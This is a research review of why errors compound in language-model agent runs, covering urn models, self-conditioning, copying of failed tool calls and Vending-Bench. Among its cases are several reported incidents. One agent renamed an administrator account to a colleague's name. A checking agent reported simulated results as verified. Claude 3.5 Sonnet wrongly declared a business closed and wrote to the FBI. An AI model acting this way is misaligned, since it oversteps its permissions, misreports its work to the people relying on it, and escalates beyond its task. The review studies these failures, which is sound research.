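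The timing of first errors is a harder test because it applies to every exchangeable model. In these models the order of steps doesn't matter, so a single error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a run, and on average it falls in the middle. If a run has several errors, the first comes earlier on average. The failed software runs in TRAVERSE averaged 27.8 steps, so their middle was at about step 14, but their first error came at step 17.8 on average, later than an exchangeable model allows. In computer use, the first error came at step 12.4 of 34.8 on average, which is before the middle and so consistent with an exchangeable model.

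First errors in software runs thus seem to come later than a Pólya urn predicts, and later than any model predicts if it assumes a hidden quality that stays constant throughout a run. A natural explanation is that agents start by reading code, where there is little to get wrong, and edit it afterwards. Looking only at failed runs could also favour late errors, because an agent has less time to repair them, and some agents may stop soon after making an error, for instance by submitting a faulty fix. The late timing suggests that the chance of an error depends on the stage of the work, which neither a Pólya urn nor a fixed error rate takes into account. In any case, it is not evidence for contagion between errors.

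### Urns that correct themselves and urns with several outcomes

Pólya's urn is a borderline case in a larger family of urns that Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth studied in 1980. In this family, the chance that the next ball is an error ball can be any function f(x) of the share x of error balls so far. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the family.

Let f(x) be the probability that the next step is an error when the share of errors so far is x. The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and fall where f(x) is less than x. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) states that, for smooth f, the share settles at a value where f(x) = x and the slope of f is at most 1. If the slope there is greater than 1, small deviations grow and the share moves away. In Pólya's urn, f(x) = x everywhere, so the share can settle at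 any value.

Bernard Friedman's 1949 urn model adds balls of both colours after each draw. Even if it adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share of each colour eventually approaches one half, as Pemantle explains. If the rule differs between the colours, the share approaches some other fixed value, which is still the same in every run. An agent might behave like this if each error also produced something useful, such as a message that shows what is wrong. Its runs on a task would then all tend towards one error rate, and the effect of a bad start would eventually fade.

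The error rate can take a very long time to settle. When f is a straight line, f(x) = u + vx with v below 1, Franchini's formulas show that the rate settles at u/(1 − v), and that its typical distance from that value after n steps shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − v). If u = 0.02 and v = 0.5, the rate settles at 4%. An agent that makes two errors in its first ten steps has an error rate of 20%, which falls on average to about 12% after 40 steps and 8% after 160. For the urn that adds 1,000 balls of one colour and one of the other, the number of draws has to grow by a factor of about 10^150 before the distance halves. Over a run of a few hundred steps, nobody could distinguish that urn from Pólya's.

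A curved f can cross the diagonal several times, which gives more than one resting value. Franchini describes a market in which each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought and follows the majority with probability p. Up to p = 5/6, the market settles at an even split. Above that, the even split is unstable and the market settles at one of two uneven splits. At p = 0.9, one product ends up with about 85% of customers and the other with 15%. When the market starts small, chance among the earliest customers largely decides which product wins. An agent with such a curve would recover from an isolated error, but a few errors close together early in a run could push it past a tipping point.

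In these urns, every run follows the same curve. Franchini also considers urns in which each run's curve is chosen at random at the start and then stays fixed. The variance of the final shares is then the average variance within a curve plus the variance between the curves' averages. Even if every run corrects itself, the runs can settle at different error rates, so persistent differences between runs don't show that errors make further errors likelier.

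### An urn measured on language models

Nobody appears to have fitted an urn model to the sequence of right and wrong steps in agents' runs, so applying these models to agents is mostly an analogy. The examples of language-model urns in Franchini's review concern artificial training data and ideal predictors, with which researchers compare a trained network. Franchini also proposes an urn model of an agent's memory, but leaves open whether any actual memory fits it.

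*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement, from agents that keep notes. The notes concerned one invented fact, such as a figure for a company that doesn't exist. The store began with ten notes, nine of which gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight notes at random, the model answered a question from them, and the software added the answer to the store as a new note, never deleting any. This setup is very nearly a Hill–Lane–Sudderth urn, with false notes as error balls.

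Five models with about 8 to 27 billion parameters did 44 runs each. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the notes false, 39 ended with less than a third false, and only 8 fell in between. Two runs of Gemma 3 27B diverged at the first step. In both runs, seven of the eight notes that the model read at that step were false, but it gave the true figure in one run and the false figure in the other. After 150 steps, 7% of the notes were false in the run that started with the true figure, compared with 99% in the other.

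Chen and colleagues then measured the urn function by recording how often each model wrote a false note after reading each number of false notes from zero to eight. They put these frequencies into a simulation in place of the model, without adjusting anything to fit the outcomes. For every model, the simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within nine percentage points of the real share. They also replaced the model with a random process that gave a false answer 30% of the time, regardless of the notes. This produced 113 of 300 runs with between 35% and 50% false notes, a range that almost no real runs fell into. The split into two groups therefore depends on models copying falsehoods more often when they read more of them.

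This is evidence of reinforcement. The models read different notes at random while the question stayed the same, so a hidden difference in difficulty can't explain the shape of the curve within a run. The results are sensitive, though, to how many runs are measured and how notes are chosen. When Chen and colleagues took the frequencies from only three runs per model, the simulation predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68% did. Choosing notes by similarity instead of at random lowered the share of bad outcomes by 50 percentage points in stores that began with one false note out of ten.

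One result also conflicts with the simple theory. Early chance events should matter less in a larger store, so starting with 80 notes instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of about 2.8, but the spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model's successive readings of the same store are less independent than the theory assumes, but they have no model of the dependence.

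The invented fact is also a worst case, because the model can't know the answer. In further runs with 36 real facts about capital cities, the models repeated a unanimous falsehood about 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. The problem also affected larger models, and all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the invented facts ended mostly false.

The urn model predicts that corrections work best early. Adding 15 true notes to a store of 10 cuts the share of false notes to 40% of its previous value, while adding them to a store of 145 cuts it only to 91%. Chen and colleagues tested this by forcing 15 of the 150 new notes to be true. Without any forced notes, 47% of runs ended with mostly false notes. The figure was 40% when the forced notes came last, 33% when they were evenly spread, and 20% when they came first. Each figure comes from only 15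 runs, but the order was the same in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule.

In theory, filtering new notes can help even more. In one of Franchini's examples, the chance that a new note is false is 0.08 + 0.75x, where x is the share of false notes in the store, and the store settles at 32% false. With a filter that lets through 20% of false notes and 90% of true ones, it settles at about 2.3%. The share would fall only to 9.5% if 32% of new notes were still false before filtering, but having fewer false notes in the store also makes new notes less likely to be false.

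The calculation assumes that the filter can recognise falsehoods better than the agent that wrote them. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that doesn't need this ability because it admits notes by majority agreement. When most of the notes in a store were false at the start, the filter kept out the corrections, and the share of false notes reached 99.3% for every model.

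## Does an earlier error cause the later ones?

Errors can cluster in a run because one leads to the next, or because the run was a bad one from the start. The order of right and wrong steps often fits both explanations. A researcher can separate them by taking one model and one task, filling the context with earlier answers, making a chosen share of them wrong, and letting the model take the next step. Because the researcher chose the number of errors in the context, it doesn't depend on how hard the task is or how well the run was going. If the model errs more often when the context contains more errors, those errors are causing the increase.

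This method measures only the effect of what the model reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that if an error also changed the environment, editing the history alone can't measure its total effect. A deleted file stays deleted even if the context never mentions it. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in succession. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they started from the repository left by earlier fixes. Bad work therefore causes later failures through the files it leaves behind, but whether the record of an error also does harm is a separate question.

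### False totals in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a version of their adding task spread over many turns. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and replies with the new running total. The prompt gives the model all the knowledge it needs, and the words give it the plan, so it only has to carry out the steps. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise a single slip would make every later turn wrong by definition.

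The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell during the conversation, whereas it would stay constant under the independent-error baseline. The same models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long conversations, so the difficulty lay in combining these operations while keeping track of a total.

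Two things change as such a conversation proceeds: the context gets longer, and it holds more errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, at an error rate they chose. Write A_1 for accuracy at the first turn and A_100(e) for accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier totals is wrong. The decline then splits into two parts:

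A_1 − A_100(e) = [A_1 − A_100(0)] + [A_100(0) − A_100(e)].

The first bracket is the loss with a fully corrected history, which the researchers attribute to context length. The second bracket compares two histories of the same length that differ only in whether the earlier totals are right. If the second bracket is positive, the model is self-conditioning, meaning that it makes more errors because its context contains its own earlier ones.

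Length and earlier errors each reduced accuracy. Even with a corrected history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, and it fell further as the injected error rate rose. Larger models lost less accuracy from length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the error rate rose.

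Sinha and colleagues suggest that size doesn't help with self-conditioning because larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context. That ability is useful when the context contains worked examples, but harmful when it contains an assistant's arithmetic mistakes. Their experiment shows the effect but doesn't test this explanation. They also report that self-conditioning grows with size, which is less certain because a small model that already does badly at turn 100 with a correct history has less accuracy to lose.

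### What thinking changes

The result was different for Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every injected error rate, even when all the earlier totals were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which trains these models by rewarding success, may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Alternatively, earlier turns may influence the models less, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context and they work on each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Thinking mode changes both things at once, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

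Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. These models had not been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context because they stopped reasoning without it. Either the lack of this training or the retained reasoning could explain why they still self-conditioned.

Prompting the models at each turn to verify their last total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, had mixed results. The Gemma models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

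Deleting old turns worked better. With a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows helped more. But a small window also shortens the context, so this test doesn't show whether the gain came from removing earlier errors or from the shorter length. Deleting old turns also works here only because the model needs nothing beyond the latest total and the next word, whereas a programmer would do worse after forgetting why a function exists.

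*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from replacing the history. In 100-turn dialogues whose questions stayed easy, three models answered 10% to 14% of questions correctly after turn 20 when they read the full dialogue, and 82% to 86% when they read a verified summary of the current state. The summary removed old errors and a lot of text, but it also supplied correct information, so it is unclear how much of the gap self-conditioning caused.

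### Reasoning models that read a wrong solution

Thinking protects models less when the context contains a wrong answer to the question they are answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions. They prompted the models to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from the open models that did best on each task, so most models were reading another model's mistakes.

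The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost a few points here and almost nothing on some of the other competitions. Qwen3-32B lost 24 points. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 57.6% to 34.2% with one wrong draft and to 23.3% with two. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong open models sometimes solve and sometimes don't, where a misleading draft can lower scores the most, so losses on an ordinary mix of problems would probably be smaller.

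The difference between the tasks may explain why Qwen3 models were immune to earlier errors in one experiment and vulnerable in the other. In the running-sum task, a false total from turn 40 isn't a candidate answer at turn 100, so the thinking models could ignore it. In the other experiment, the earlier error was a wrong draft, which is a candidate answer, and the prompt directed the models to read it. The immunity that Sinha and colleagues found may therefore depend on a task in which models can ignore their earlier outputs without losing accuracy.

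Most models did much worse with a wrong draft than with no draft, even when they were told the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B also did badly when it had itself judged the draft incorrect, while the Nemotron models largely recovered in those cases.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that bad context also narrows the range of answers a model gives. They put the same wrong answer into the assistant's earlier turns, up to ten times, and then asked the question again. In seven small open models, wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond increasingly matched the planted one. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of wrong answers matched it, depending on the model. About a third would match by chance, because each question has three wrong options and the researchers picked one at random to plant.

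Larger models had the same weakness. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average. The loss was 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer, so it mattered little who appeared to have made the mistake. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another experiment in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it no longer appeared as their own thought. A model may be about as likely to follow its own errors as a user's, but less likely to correct its own.

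Correct answers in the context also narrow a model's output. On three of five coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same solution in all 50 attempts when its earlier turns contained a working program. Without that example, it wrote between 3 and 27 different solutions to those problems. Models thus tend to stay close to their context whether it is right or wrong, which does harm when the context is wrong and the task needs a new idea. However, Nam and colleagues gave the models no feedback on their mistakes, whereas an agent often receives an error message after a failed action.

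### Errors in agents' own runs

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They counted cases in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that these were 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA.

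These figures show how common the pattern is, but not what causes it. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with corrected histories, and an agent that can't solve a task may repeat itself because it has no better idea. They acknowledge that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement. The running sum avoids that difficulty, but it has one correct plan, no tools and no choice of action, so success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

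Lee's comparison of runs by the same model on the same task comes closer to a causal answer. The runs come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office, web and programming tasks that take about 20 turns each and together involve 604 tools in 32 applications. The model always failed in 1,485 model-task pairs, always succeeded in 286, and had mixed outcomes in 515.

Lee measured how closely a run followed the usual path by comparing the set of tools it used, T, with a reference set, C. The reference set contains the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. The score is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the combined set:

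|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

In the mixed pairs, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones. Lee concludes that leaving the usual path causes failure.

The two runs in each pair use the same model and task, but the model's random choices while generating text affect both which tools it uses and whether it succeeds. If it misreads the instructions in one run, that mistake may lead it to use odd tools and also cause it to fail. Lee concedes that the data can't rule out an unobserved cause of this kind.

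Failure could also lower the score directly. The scores of successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable halfway through, and clearly different only at the end. Lee takes this as a sign of gradual drift. But failing runs may try extra tools, and may never call the ones that finish the job. In Lee's example, the reference set has three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. The failed run never wrote the file, which lowered its score.

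The link between consecutive calls is better evidence. Lee found that a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path if the one before it was, based on 35,045 pairs of calls with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The effect was somewhat stronger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in those that succeeded (20.7 points). Lee's regression compares calls within each run, so a hidden difference between runs that is fixed from the start can't explain the result. If every call in a 24-call run had the same independent 18% chance of being off-path, this method would give about −4 points, because for any given run average, an off-path call leaves a slightly lower average for the run's other calls.

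A quality that changes during the run could produce the call-to-call effect even if no call influences the next. Suppose that five consecutive calls out of 24 fall in an awkward part of the task and each have a 60% chance of being off-path, while the others have a 7% chance. The regression would then give an effect of about 21 points. The call-to-call effect might therefore reflect drift over the run or a difficult stretch of the task, and the data don't distinguish these from a true effect of one call on another.

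Lee also tried comparing runs before and after their first off-path call. The comparison failed its validity check because runs that left the path early already had lower scores before they left. Lee says these runs were already drifting. But a run uses only tools from the reference set until its first off-path call, so its score up to then depends on how many of them it has used, and runs that leave early have had less time to use them. Lee found no significant effect of the first off-path call on success, and runs that left the path earlier were no more likely to fail.

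Lee simulated a monitor that checks runs three quarters of the way through and restarts the third with the lowest scores. Predicted success among these runs rose by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not actually restart any runs, and the prediction assumes that each new run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. A simpler estimate puts the gain at about 4 or 5 points, because 763 of the 1,545 runs in the mixed pairs succeeded (49%), and an ordinary fresh attempt would succeed about that often. A working monitor would also have to estimate when a run was three quarters complete.

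### A corrected history in an uncorrected world

If the errors an agent sees in its history cause it to make more, hiding them should help. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this in a working environment, AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. They saved the state at 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value. From each saved state, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued the task with four versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that were right at the end.

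| History that the model read | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Rewritten, as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |
| Original plus a note without useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |

Hiding the error made matters worse, partly because the grid still held the wrong value while the history showed that entry as correct. But most of the loss fell on entries that the rewritten step didn't mention, and the researchers have no explanation for this. The truthful note helped mainly with the entry it named, where it gave the model the answer.

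They found a similar pattern in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They varied both whether a database change had been made and whether the history contained a report of success or failure. When the change was missing, a false report of success reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a false report of failure reduced it from 49% to 38%. The success and failure reports also differed in wording and detail, which may explain part of the effect.

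What 2026 models read about their past thus affects their performance, but this effect differs from self-conditioning. The models were misinformed about the state of the world, and in AgentCE-Bench they had taken over runs that other models had begun. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't vary the number of errors in the history.

The evidence for self-conditioning is strongest for models that answer without thinking, from 4 billion to roughly a trillion parameters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests the same Qwen3 models but measures the parts of a step separately, so it isn't a direct replication. For smaller reasoning models, the effect depends on the task. Qwen3 ignored false totals but followed wrong drafts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed small losses on competition mathematics. None of these experiments varied the number of a model's own errors in long agent runs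 with the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in such runs is unknown.

### Training on injected errors

Researchers have also tried to make models less sensitive to earlier errors by including errors in their training. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the conversation and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They compared this with the same training without planted errors, using three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On average, accuracy was 43% higher when the context held three earlier wrong answers and 60% higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gains varied widely. With earlier wrong answers in the context, Gemma 2 2B rose from 25% to 63% on questions about social situations, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 58% on logical reasoning.

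Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it checked a draft and, if the draft was wrong, solved the problem again from the beginning. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on 2024 AIME problems but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on 2025 problems. Without a draft, the original model solved about 52% of the problems from each year. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

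Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had less success in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and used imitation to train models to recognise and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and models often repeated their own mistakes after noticing them. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to the difference between artificial errors and the ones a model makes itself.

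Ross and colleagues described this problem in imitation learning, where a learner needs practice in the situations its own behaviour produces. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice because the model learns from its own attempts. Nam and colleagues' method provides it only partly, since the model writes its own answers but the errors it reads are planted. That may be why their models learned to resist a planted mistake but didn't reliably get better at correcting their own answers over several turns.

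## How is an error carried forward through the context?

An error can affect a later step only through something that lasts until then. This may be text in the context, which the model can copy or reason from, or a change to a file or service. Wang and colleagues describe a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, in which one odd decision did damage in both ways.

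The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was working from an administrator's account, and it used the user administration page to rename that account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the directory. It then sent a different colleague its question in a message addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository uncopied and the account still renamed.

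Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside its own context. The run stayed stuck because the agent falsely believed that Turner had received the question. If he had, waiting would have been reasonable, at least for a while. Two observations contained evidence of the problem, but the agent didn't act on them. Resetting the agent's context to the moment before the renaming would have removed the false belief, but it wouldn't have restored the account's name. Each of the 81 reports may also have made the next more likely, since language models tend to repeat text already in their context.

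### Copying a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and let the model continue. This record can make the model more likely to repeat the call, even though the error message should have the opposite effect. In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Esmail Gumaan tested six small open models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the record made the same call more likely in all of them.

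Each test item contains the goal of a run, the steps that have succeeded so far, and a faulty call made by altering the correct one, for example by leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. All the models got the same faulty calls. If each had made its own, the larger models' mistakes would have been rarer and harder, so comparing models by size would have meant little. One set of items came from a simulated office with twelve tools, and another from short Python programs, each broken by one change.

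Write C for the context before the attempt, a for the faulty call and o for the error message. Let π(a | C) be the probability that the model writes exactly a after reading C. The corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o).

A positive gain means that the failure record made the call less likely. In the office tasks, the gain averaged −17.4 nats (natural-log units), or about −1.03 nats per token of the call, so the record made each token about 2.8 times as likely. The effect per token was about the same size in the three models tested on program repair.

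The exact text of a whole call is so improbable at the start that even a huge relative increase might not matter, so Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, the models wrote the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B produced none, although the failed call became more likely for them too.

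To separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The change in log-probability then splits into a copying term and a meaning term:

−G is the sum of two changes in the log-probability of a under π. The first is the change from adding a and n to the context C, and the second is the change from replacing n with o:

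−G = [log π(a | C + a + n) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C + a + o) − log π(a | C + a + n)].

The copying term, the first bracket, accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats in the office tasks, or 83%. The meaning term, which measures how the model responds to learning that the call failed, added 2.8 nats. It should have been negative, but perhaps it was positive because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the message made repeating the faulty program slightly less likely, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

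Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, which shares most of its text with the faulty one, but the faulty call gained about 13 nats more. In tests on two of the models, the wording of the error message hardly mattered. Naming the right argument made no measurable difference, and quoting the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. A second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats, and a third brought that increase to 4.0.

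### Removing or blocking the failed call

If copying causes most of the damage, a harness should keep the failed call out of the context or prevent the model from writing it again. Gumaan tried both, along with simpler remedies, in free runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per run.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Runs that ended in a loop |
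|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both, but blocked the text of failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

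Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repeats because it restored the exact context that had produced the failure. Under greedy decoding, a model given the same context writes the same call. With random sampling, it could write a different one, so this result doesn't show that deletion is a bad approach in general.

A description avoids both problems because it changes the context without including the call's text. In the frozen test items, the description removed 76% of the increase in log-probability. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that leaving out the call mattered more than explaining the error.

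If the text the model has written so far matches all but the last token of a failed call, the harness blocks that last token. The model can still write a corrected call with the same beginning, but the block doesn't make it fix the mistake. In one task, the model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

Fewer repeats didn't lead to more solved tasks. The model solved 10 of the 24 tasks with the standard harness, 10 with the block, and 8 with the description. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number to 14, although it had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat in the frozen items, and Gumaan offers no explanation. Many of the model's errors didn't involve repetition. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the task needed a tool call.

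These models are far smaller than those that run most agents in 2026, and the effect shrinks with size. Within the SmolLM2 family, it fell from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion. This was because the larger model copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a prediction.

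The experiments on larger models didn't measure whether the record of a failed call makes a model more likely to repeat the call. For example, Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers, and Pakhomov and colleagues used notes about a mistake.

### Defending an earlier answer

A model can also carry an error forward by making new false statements that are consistent with it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given US state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then gave reasons. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly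 denied that 13 was a factor of 9677.

Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So in most cases the model could have rejected the claim, but produced it to support an answer it had already given. A general bias towards answering "no" could explain this pattern for the prime numbers, where both the wrong answer and the later correct one were "no", but not for the senators and flights, where the models first wrongly answered "yes".

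Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the model giving its answer before its reasoning. The questions take several steps of reasoning, but a model that answers first has to produce the answer in one step. Prompting the model to think step by step made errors much rarer. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained claims that it rejected when asked about them separately, because a mistake in the reasoning became a premise for what followed. Reasoning models also work through a problem before they answer, so they have the same advantage and could in principle have the same weakness.

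### False beliefs in 95 failed runs

Agents often write a plan or a list of facts and then work from it for many steps, so a false entry can become a premise for everything that follows. Wang and colleagues studied this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The language model Claude annotated the runs, looking for the earliest fault that led to each failure and for any evidence against that fault.

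Most of the runs (88) come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. In these runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and failure was 67% of the run. The wrong information usually began as one agent's belief, reached another agent in a message, and then shaped an action.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In 60 of them (88%), an agent either received the evidence and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and continued anyway (19 runs). For example, one checking agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

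An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same belief, so the same loop came back in a different form.

The 88% covers only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and went on to succeed. An annotator looking back over a failed run can also spot contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of it. Wang and colleagues don't report having human annotators check Claude's judgements about evidence. Some agents also never had the chance to act on late evidence. In 55% of the annotated runs of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that directed the others, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

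Experiments with planted errors give better evidence that false messages cause failures. Wang and colleagues cite one with 29,000 executions, in which researchers inserted faults into the messages between agents. About a fifth of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. Teams in which information could take an alternative path still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in a chain or a hierarchy. A single agent's record can also become corrupted when its harness shortens a long context. If a summary changes "not checked" to "verified", later steps use a claim that appears more certain than it did in the original text.

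### Files and services that later steps inherit

Later steps also work from the files an agent has changed, and a bad edit can spoil nearly finished work. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 runs in which SWE-agent failed because its edits were poor, and finds 97 in which the agent wrote almost correct code and then corrupted it.

Such a breakdown appeared in some form in 64% of the longest quarter of runs, compared with 22% of the shortest quarter. But *Coherence Collapse* separates corrupted code from what it calls confused thrashing, which made up 29% of the failures. Thrashing accounts for the link with length, and it probably makes runs longer rather than resulting from their length. Corruption of almost correct code was no more likely in longer runs. The gap between the good edit and the corruption was just longer, which is unsurprising because a longer run has room for a longer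 gap.

Changes to outside services are harder to contain, because an agent may not know whether its action took effect. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may wrongly conclude that the payment failed and send another. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the service can recognise a repeat. In LIMBO, another cited benchmark, an identifier on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The method needs more care with agents than with ordinary programs, which resend the same request. A model writes the request again and may word it differently, in which case an identifier computed from the text would no longer match.

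### Derailments in a simulated business

Long runs also fill the context, which could cause agents to fail even without earlier errors. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examined this with a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and told a helper agent to fill the machine. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages. At every step the agent read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also keep notes.

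Every model had runs that went off course, often from the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning. They came later in the day, so its helper couldn't find them. Checking again later would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead took the missing stock for a system failure and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as theft and wrote to the FBI. Each conclusion made some sense given the one before it, but all of them depended on the original mistaken assumption.

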